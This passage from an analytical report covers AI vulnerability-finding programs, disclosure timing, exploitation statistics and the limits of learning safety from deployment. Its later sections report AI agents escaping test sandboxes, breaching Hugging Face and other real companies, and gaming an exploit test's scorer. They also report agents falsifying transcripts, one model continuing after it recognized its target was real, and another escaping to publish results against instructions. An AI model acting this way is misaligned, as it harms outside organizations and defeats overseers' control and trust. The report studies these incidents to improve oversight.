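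Ten days is too short to judge the final result. OpenAI said it had sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious, and was arranging to send the rest. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were "coming in faster than the new reports", though he added "if true". This is a hopeful sign from someone in a position to know, but he was giving an impression rather than a measurement.

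### What slows repairs down

Even after receiving a correct report, a maintainer must reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is, and find a fix that doesn't break programs that depend on the old behaviour. The same mistake may occur elsewhere in the code, and older versions still in use may need separate patches. The number of reports has also been growing. According to Google figures reported by ITPro, monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled between January and October.

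The 90-day limit doesn't give a maintainer with 50 reports any more time to deal with them. If the finder publishes on schedule, attackers learn about unfixed flaws, but if the finder keeps waiting, the maintainer has less reason to hurry. In June, Garrity found ten entries in Anthropic's ledger that were past 90 days and still undisclosed, with 168 more due soon.

A small calculation helps to compare the remedies. Suppose a maintainer spends v hours checking each report, w hours writing a patch for a real flaw and r hours reviewing and testing it. If a share q of the reports is real, the time needed for each repair is

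v/q + w + r.

The first term grows as the share of real reports falls, because the maintainer has to check more reports to find one real flaw. Suppose v is 2, w is 4 and r is 3, and the maintainer has 18 hours a week. These times are invented, but the shares of real reports in the table come from the security firms and curl.

| Share of reports that are real | Repairs a week if the maintainer writes the patches | Repairs a week if an AI model writes them |
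|---|---|---|
| 94% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 24% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Automatic patches help in both rows, but much more when the reports are accurate. A maintainer who gets accurate reports without patches is still better off than one who gets patches for mostly false reports. The table shows a favorable case for AI patches, in which they need no correction and take no longer to review than the maintainer's own.

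### Automatic patches

OpenAI has put the most effort into patching. Its June 2026 post *Daybreak* announced an update to its Codex Security tool as part of a move from finding flaws to automating the whole repair. For the Linux run, OpenAI gave its model the relevant source code and told it to match the style of the surrounding code, check the patch, and look for variants of the mistake.

A patch written by a model saves maintainers time, and for simple mistakes it may save most of the work. An exploit for the flaw also provides a useful test, since a patch that doesn't stop it has failed. But a patch can stop one exploit and leave another way to reach the flaw, or it can cause a new fault. Someone who understands the program still has to decide whether to accept the patch. If models can write patches faster than maintainers can review them, the delay will shift from writing patches to reviewing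 them.

### Self-service scanning

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service, on 8 October because it had too few reviewers. Maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by the launch Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but reviewed only about 6,000. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

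The service lets maintainers choose when the reports arrive, which should suit those who asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers also know their own code, so they may recognize a false report in minutes when an outsider would need hours. But Anthropic's paid reviewers no longer check the reports first, so q in the calculation above falls and a volunteer has to do the extra checking. Garrity makes this complaint about curl.

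Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. In early November the dashboard listed 3,225 direct reports, after Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If these come from the same set as the nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, roughly a third of that set were duplicates or mistakes that Anthropic later recognized. Anthropic could have removed many of them before sending the reports, which would have taken it little effort and spared maintainers real work.

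### Paying for people

Another remedy is to pay people to do the sorting and repairs. In Patch the Planet, a joint project with OpenAI, the security firm Trail of Bits assigns its engineers to more than 30 open-source projects. They use OpenAI's models to find flaws, and they work with the maintainers on patches. OpenAI's project page describes a system that searches for variants of known vulnerabilities, removes duplicates and probable false alarms, and passes the strongest evidence to an engineer for confirmation, so maintainers see far fewer bad reports.

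The engineers can also leave behind useful tools. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a fuzzing system for zlib, a compression library used in a huge number of programs. Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to see what makes it fail. A project that keeps such a system running can catch new mistakes before they reach users, without another round of outside reports.

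This approach is probably the most reliable, but it is hard to extend. Anthropic's scan alone led to reports for 680 projects, more than twenty times as many as Patch the Planet began with. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort their reports. Neither company has shown how many extra repairs its support produced.

Anthropic's funding suggests that it prioritized finding flaws over fixing them. Its $100 million in model credits for Glasswing was 25 times its $4 million in donations to open-source security. Partners can also use the credits to write patches, so the two sums don't correspond exactly to discovery and repair. But credits can't pay a volunteer maintainer to take a month off from other work, as donations can. Even with that money, new people need time to learn a complicated program before they can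 safely change it.

### From a patch to a protected machine

Anthropic's dashboard and OpenAI's Linux figures track vulnerabilities only until they are patched. Anthropic warns that a patch may not be widely installed, so neither company's figures can show how many people early access has protected.

How quickly a repair reaches users depends on the product. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's repairs can reach most users within days. By contrast, the companies that distribute Linux must add a kernel repair to their own versions, and a phone maker may have to test it on each model before sending it out. A hospital may then delay the update because it can't switch off a machine that patients need.

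During that time the patch itself can help attackers, as shown by the Firefox exploits built from Mozilla's published fixes. The risk is greatest for owners who update late, who often have the fewest staff. Anthropic advises them to shorten their testing and to use protections that don't depend on any particular patch, such as a second form of identification at login. OpenAI's researchers recommend isolating programs from each other, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest. According to Help Net Security, the researchers would now treat any ordinary user account on a Linux machine without the latest patches as equivalent to full control for a well-resourced attacker.

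## Have attacks and losses fallen?

No public figures show that attacks or losses have fallen because of the access programs that developers opened in 2026. Attackers exploited more vulnerabilities than in 2025, and one count of ransomware victims reached a record. A British count of serious incidents fell sharply, but most of the period it covers came before the programs could have had much effect.

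Defenders use restricted models to find and fix flaws, but the outcomes that matter to the public are how many flaws attackers exploit, how many organizations they break into and how much money victims lose. These outcomes may not improve even when defenders fix more flaws, for example if users don't install the patches. According to the telecoms company Verizon, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that scans detected and that CISA lists as known to be under attack (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

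### Exploited vulnerabilities

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides the most detailed recent data series. Google published the figures on 30 September and the data end in August, although ITPro later called them October figures.

Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Disclosures also rise when defenders search harder, so the increase isn't a bad sign in itself. The number of exploited vulnerabilities is closer to an outcome. Google recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about 70%, from 10.5 to 18, based on the figures in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of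 flaw* (2026), although the article describes the growth as almost 100%.

Google thinks most of the increase came from attackers exploiting flaws that were already public, possibly with AI tools that analyse patches. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). If the totals include them, zero-days account for 3 of the 7.5 extra exploited flaws a month. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, which had 22, compared with an average of about 9.4 over the first seven months.

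Attackers can use published information quickly. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of publication, and five more groups within a week.

VulnCheck found a smaller rise. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities with their first evidence of exploitation between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. These figures stop before Google's August jump. They also include older flaws, and about 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes Google's total as covering flaws that became public and were attacked within the same period.

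The full version of the report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), supports Google's explanation. In the first half of 2026, attackers began exploiting 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that this share isn't an exact measure of zero-days, because a vendor sometimes publishes a warning before the flaw gets its CVE number.

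Other catalogues give very different totals. In its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the security company Flashpoint compares its own list with CISA's. The website Zero Day Clock combines several lists.

| Source | Period in 2026 | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | January–June | 82 |
| Flashpoint | January–June | 239 |
| VulnCheck | January–June | 495 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | January–August | 141 |
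| Zero Day Clock | January–August | 674 |

The catalogues cover different software and accept different evidence, so it only makes sense to compare each one with its own earlier figures. The ratio of exploited flaws to published ones is also misleading, because it can fall even if exploitation doesn't. VulnCheck's version fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026, but Zero Day Clock points out that more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws even if the software hasn't changed.

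### Incidents and losses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes one of the few official series that extend past Glasswing's launch. The figures below come from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) and, for earlier years, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents that needed NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
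|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | not given | not given | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The fall from 204 to 80 is large, but Glasswing existed for less than five months of the last year. The 2025 figure was also unusually high, and 80 is close to the number for 2024. Nationally significant incidents fell from 48% of supported cases to 24%, which could mean attacks became less serious or staff classified them differently. The count also depends heavily on which category of incident is used. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying the agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organizations in the year to May 2026.

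Better code would have prevented only some of these incidents. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) summarizes the NCSC's finding that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses, including software that nobody had patched in time. In the real attacks where the NCSC saw AI used, it had not made a new class of attack possible.

The ransomware figures are less encouraging. The security company GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 victims in the third quarter of 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). Another company, Zscaler, counted 7,366 victims in the year to March, just before Glasswing, or about 1,840 a quarter (Hinton, 2026, *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*). The two companies may count differently, so the difference doesn't prove that attacks rose by half.

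Zscaler counts victims named on leak sites, where criminals publish stolen data, usually to pressure victims who haven't paid. If more victims refuse to pay, more names may appear without any increase in attacks. Among GuidePoint's clients, the share who paid fell from 9 of 18 to 6 of 29 in a year. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the total fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million. The sample is tiny, but it shows why the average payment is a poor measure of total losses.

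US insurers received 20% more cyber claims in 2025, according to Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. But the number of policies rose 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. The loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to losses, rose from 48.7% to 53%, but insurers had also been cutting prices, which raises the ratio even if losses stay the same.

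Two insurers reported opposite trends in losses before the access programs began. Coalition (2026) reported that its average loss fell 19% in 2025, to $116,000. *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives a record average of $221,000 for At-Bay. The two insurers have different customers, so a fair comparison with 2026 would have to follow one insurer's customers over time.

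Resilience (2026), a third insurer, found no losses in its claims data for the first half of 2026 from attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system) or misuse of AI agents. This category excludes ordinary phishing messages written with AI, and Resilience believes AI is making phishing more effective. Attacks that relied on human error, mainly phishing and fraud, caused 85% of its losses, and patches rarely stop such attacks.

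Losses also depend heavily on a few large cases. Ransomware made up 5.8% of Resilience's claims but 73% of its losses. In New Zealand, reported losses rose 118% to $12.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 (NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*), then fell 75% to $3.2 million in the fourth (NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*). Because losses vary this much, a drop in one quarter after an access program opens would be very weak evidence that the program had reduced them.

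### Why a rise is not failure and a low count is not success

Suppose there were 100 successful attacks a month before an access program and 120 afterwards. The published figures would be the same whether the program helped or did harm. If attackers' better tools would otherwise have raised the number to 150, the program prevented 30 attacks a month. If the number would otherwise have reached only 110, the program added 10 a month, perhaps because attackers learned about vulnerabilities from its patches.

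The low number of attacks on flaws found through Glasswing is equally hard to interpret. By July, 126 of Anthropic's findings had a published CVE number, and VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on only one. In November Garrity still said that "almost none are being exploited", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He considers this evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a supporter of Glasswing could just as easily claim that the project had prevented the attacks.

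But one exploited flaw in 126 is consistent with VulnCheck's overall ratio of 1.4%. At that ratio, we would expect about 1.8, and chance alone would produce one or none almost half the time. VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws found with AI, including Anthropic's, and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%.

Maintainers may have fixed the Glasswing flaws before attackers could use them. Attackers may also have had no interest in them, because the software was obscure or there was an easier way in. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, and evidence of attacks often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public.

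The count also leaves out thousands of flaws that Anthropic had found but not made public, which could be the most informative. A flaw usually gets a public CVE number around the time its patch comes out, so most of the 126 have probably been patched. If an attacker independently found and used one of the private flaws, outsiders could not connect the attack with Anthropic's finding.

### What older research says about disclosure

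Economists studied how disclosure affects repairs and attacks long before AI models could find serious flaws. A software vendor pays to write a patch, but its customers suffer much of the harm from an attack, so the vendor may take longer to release it than is best for everyone. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analysed this problem mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* and concluded that a public body can reduce total harm by shortening the time a vendor gets before disclosure.

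Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) then studied real vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising the chance of a patch from 1% to 2.5% a day would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

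In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked when a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw, then gradually declined. Patches for flaws that were already public reduced attacks.

The finding about attacks probably still holds, and the BeyondTrust case suggests that AI may make the spike come sooner. The finding about patching speed is less certain to apply to Glasswing. A company facing a deadline can move engineers from other work, but a volunteer maintainer may have nobody to move. A maintainer who can make two repairs a week will finish about 26 in 90 days but only eight or nine in 30.

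There is still a good argument for shorter deadlines, because keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time if many people have models that can find it. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for zero-days, will reduce its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). That change will test whether vendors can fix flaws that quickly.

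Users also face shorter deadlines. Garrity notes that CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days in the most urgent cases.

### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could compare how the number of successful attacks changed among Glasswing's first 50 or so members and among the 150 or so that joined in June, over the period when only the first group had access. This method is called difference-in-differences.

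In an invented example, each group starts with 10 incidents a quarter for every 100 organizations. The early group falls to 8 and the later group rises to 12. The estimated effect is the early group's change minus the later group's change:

(8 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −4.

The estimate uses the later group's rise to represent what would have happened to the early group without access. It is correct only if both groups would have followed the same trend without access, and if the early group's access didn't affect the later group.

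Neither condition is likely to hold. Anthropic chose its first partners partly because they were large and important, and many already had excellent security teams that might have improved anyway (selection bias). The early group's access could also affect the later group (spillover). Repairs to shared software such as Linux protect both groups, and attackers who find the early group harder to attack may turn to the later one. The table shows how each problem would affect the example.

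| What would have happened without the program | Estimated effect | True effect on the early group | True effect on the later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups rise to 12 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Selection: the early group falls to 9 anyway, and the later group rises to 12 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Shared repairs: both groups would have risen to 14 | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| Diverted attacks: both groups would have stayed at 10 | −4 | −2 | +2 |

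In the last row, the program mostly moves incidents from one group to the other, although it appears to prevent four. If the two groups were the same size, the total number of incidents wouldn't change.

The real groups are also too small to show whether the program helped. At these rates, incidents would fall from five to four among the 50 early organizations and rise from 15 to 18 among the 150 later ones. Chance alone would give the estimate of −4 a 95% range of about −18 to +10. Researchers would also have less than a full quarter to compare the groups, because Anthropic admitted the second group only about eight weeks after the first, and many repairs take longer than that to reach users.

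Researchers could get a longer comparison by using organizations that first got a Mythos model in October, but these organizations applied for access and may differ even more from the ones Anthropic chose. Researchers would need to define an incident the same way for all groups and have records from well before April. Insurers or regulators would be better sources than the participants, because an organization with a new security tool may detect break-ins it would previously have missed, so its count could rise even as its security improved.

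A lottery would remove most of the selection problem. When a developer has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could choose at random who gets access first and compare them with those who wait. Repairs shared with everyone would still help both groups, so the comparison would measure the benefit of direct access better than the benefit to everyone.

To measure the wider benefit, researchers could randomize the flaws instead of the organizations. Anthropic can't report its whole backlog at once, so it could report equally serious flaws in random order, with urgent ones always first. Researchers would then check whether attackers exploited fewer of the flaws that maintainers heard about early. This would measure protection for everyone who uses the software, whether or not they have access to the model.

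Such a study would have to be very large, because attackers exploit few flaws. If they exploited 1.3% of the flaws reported late and half that share of those reported early, researchers would need about 3,600 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws by November, fewer than the 7,000 or more needed in total, so several developers would probably have to take part.

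## Which risks cannot be learned about through deployment?

A study of Anthropic's backlog could show whether early reports protect users only after attackers had exploited about 70 flaws. Researchers could accept that because attackers exploit hundreds of flaws a year anyway. They could not test a biology safeguard this way, because they would have to wait for a similar number of engineered epidemics.

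### Five conditions for learning from use

Developers can rely on learning from use when early harms meet five conditions. The harms must be small enough to bear, visible to someone who will tell the developer, and reversible by the developer. They must appear before access widens much further. They must also resemble later harms, because otherwise fixing the cause of one won't prevent the next.

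A safeguard that blocks honest users meets all five conditions. The users lose some time, complain at once and regain access when the developer fixes the fault, and the fix also helps later users. More serious risks meet fewer of the conditions.

| Risk | Small at first? | Visible? | Soon apparent? | Reversible? | Similar to later harms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse of a hosted model | Usually | Partly | Often, though a careful spy may stay hidden for months | Access is, but theft of data isn't | Partly, because attackers adapt |
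| Biological misuse | Perhaps not | Hardly | Perhaps not for months or years | Not once a disease spreads | Unknown |
| Release of an open-weight model | Usually | Not to the developer | Often not | No | Less so as people modify their copies |
| Autonomous agents | So far | Only with close monitoring | Only if someone checks the records | Mostly, so far | Doubtful as agents become more capable |

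Cyber misuse comes closest to meeting the conditions for learning through deployment. The espionage campaign of 2025 led to a handful of break-ins, and Anthropic used what it learned to improve its classifiers. But an attack that shut down a power grid would not meet the condition that early harms are small.

Biological misuse is the worst case of a risk that developers can't learn about through deployment. They can't observe what happens in a laboratory, and the scientists there may not use a chatbot at all. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialized genome models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. A company that monitors only its chatbot would not detect such work.

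The developer of an open-weight model could offer it through a server for a few months before releasing the weights. This would show how people use the original model, but not what they would do after fine-tuning it to remove its refusals.

### What a record without incidents proves

A developer may point out that a model has caused no serious incident so far. How reassuring this is depends on the number of uses. If each use has a chance p of causing an incident, and uses are independent, the chance of no incident in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

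(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect.

After 10,000 uses without an incident, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the incident rate at about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 incidents, though the true number may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is.

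*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If monitoring detects only a tenth of incidents, 10,000 uses provide as much evidence as 1,000 fully observed ones. The upper bound on the incident rate then rises to 0.3%, which allows up to 30,000 incidents in 10 million uses.

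| Uses with no detected incident | Upper bound for 10 million uses if monitoring sees every incident | Upper bound if it sees a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 30 | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 | 10 |

Drug-safety specialists face a similar problem because doctors don't report every side effect. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests correcting for this by repeating a calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten. Multiplying has no effect when the count is zero, so a developer that has observed no misuse has to reduce n instead. To do that, it needs to know what share of misuse it detects, and developers have no good public estimate of that share.

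The uses must also be independent. If 100 customers each send 100 nearly identical requests, the 10,000 requests may reveal little more than 100 different ones would, and the bound is closer to 3%. Limiting a release to a few users keeps early harm small but also limits the variety of requests, so those users can't reveal a problem that arises once in millions of varied requests.

Attackers violate the rule's assumptions. They look for the requests most likely to get past the safeguards, change their approach after each refusal and can share whatever works. A model may go a year without an incident before somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Future users may also differ from past ones, so good behaviour by Glasswing's selected partners is poor evidence of what the public would do with the same model.

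### How agents in a test broke into Hugging Face

Some harm occurs before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the exploit test ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research prototype it never intended to release. It had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes sealed off from the internet and from one another, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

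According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers (server processes) that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used login details that customers of other services had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

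METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

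Many of these agents were given tasks that nobody could complete as intended. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden flags without solving the tasks. The agents wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

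METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop attacks by agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier, as its own chronology shows.

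| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | An alarm about suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
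| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and added protections, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm about unusual activity in the same service | OpenAI stopped the tests and on 20 July linked its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably been involved. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it.

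Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The incidents in May and June largely met the conditions for learning, since they were small and some staff saw them within days, but the company didn't learn from them in time. To do so, information about an early failure has to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the work.

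METR can't confirm this chronology because the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response were outside the scope of its investigation. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, but METR says no redaction was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

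OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the attack. In preliminary experiments, the models were less than a hundredth as likely to attack forbidden infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that customers get. This means the models were most dangerous while OpenAI was testing them. Identity checks and access tiers could not have helped, since no outside user was involved.

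### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, breaching three organizations in all.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither the company nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew that this was untrue. The models therefore treated real systems as parts of the exercise. The three incidents went differently:

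- Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, but it kept going.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further into its systems. The model had considered that the internet might be real, but talked itself out of the idea.
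- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, at least twelve weeks before Anthropic found it. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The developer and the outside victim can therefore both fail to notice harm, even when the developer has a full record of what its model did.

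The incidents were also rare enough for a smaller review to miss. If Anthropic had checked 10,000 random runs, it would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began looking. It started the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organizations on 27 July. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about their surroundings. That is fair for most of what happened, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing a real company. Anthropic also cautions against reading too much into its newest model's better behaviour, since the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

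Outsiders have since gained a better view of such internal risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's written report, and the company could have vetoed the review.

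### A model that OpenAI paused in time

Internal use can also produce a warning that a company acts on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored them. The model soon misbehaved in ways earlier tests had not revealed.

In one case, staff asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when they met similar obstacles.

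OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions and can interrupt them. These actions, like an attacker's requests, may look harmless one at a time.

OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

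This case met the conditions better than the Hugging Face attack did. The model had few users, they were monitored, and OpenAI could switch it off. OpenAI also quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already read it and used the idea in their own work. That idea was harmless, but a leaked exploit or a dangerous biological method would have been just as impossible to recall.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had learned a lot about one internal use of AI while a serious failure went unnoticed in another. The cyber tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so good results from monitored staff use were no evidence that the tests were safe.

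### Will the next failure look like the last?

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and said it "might be the last one we get". This is a prediction, not a finding, but it raises the question of whether later harms will resemble early ones, which is the hardest condition to check.

Investigators could reconstruct much of the attack because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI found that the agents' reasoning was highly explicit even about attempts to deceive the scorer. A later model may write less about what it is doing, as Astra already did in OpenAI's tests.

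Records of actions may also become less reliable. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found successful falsification, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. If a future model did alter those logs, the developer might see no incidents, and an unsafe model would appear safer under the rule of three with every use.

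### Learning before exposure

Developers can study some of these failures in settings where no harm can result, as OpenAI did with the planted target in its honeypot test. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

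Anthropic could measure this improvement without exposing any real company. The rates don't predict how often the models would escape during ordinary work, because the scenarios gave them few ways to succeed without escaping. Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better partly because it suspected more often that it was being tested.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can seem safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test request will produce a bad answer, rather than only recording whether it does. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones rise predictably as the number of requests grows. A developer can extend that trend to forecast how likely the worst requests are to produce a bad answer at a larger scale.

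The forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, for example from 10,000 requests to 10 million. The method provides information that the rule of three can't, because a request with a 1% chance of a dangerous answer is a warning even if every answer so far was safe. But it extends a trend from the requests a developer has tested, so it can't predict the risk from an attacker who invents a different kind of request.

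### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, researchers can test whether AI helps people do laboratory work by giving them tasks that resemble dangerous ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

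For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know each participant's group.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
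| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI grew cells about six days sooner, and its members tended to get further through each task even when they didn't finish it. Using the pooled evidence from all five tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

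These results are evidence against the prediction that mid-2025 models would let most beginners do this work, but they don't rule out that the models gave some dangerous help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core sequence, nearly three times the actual share.

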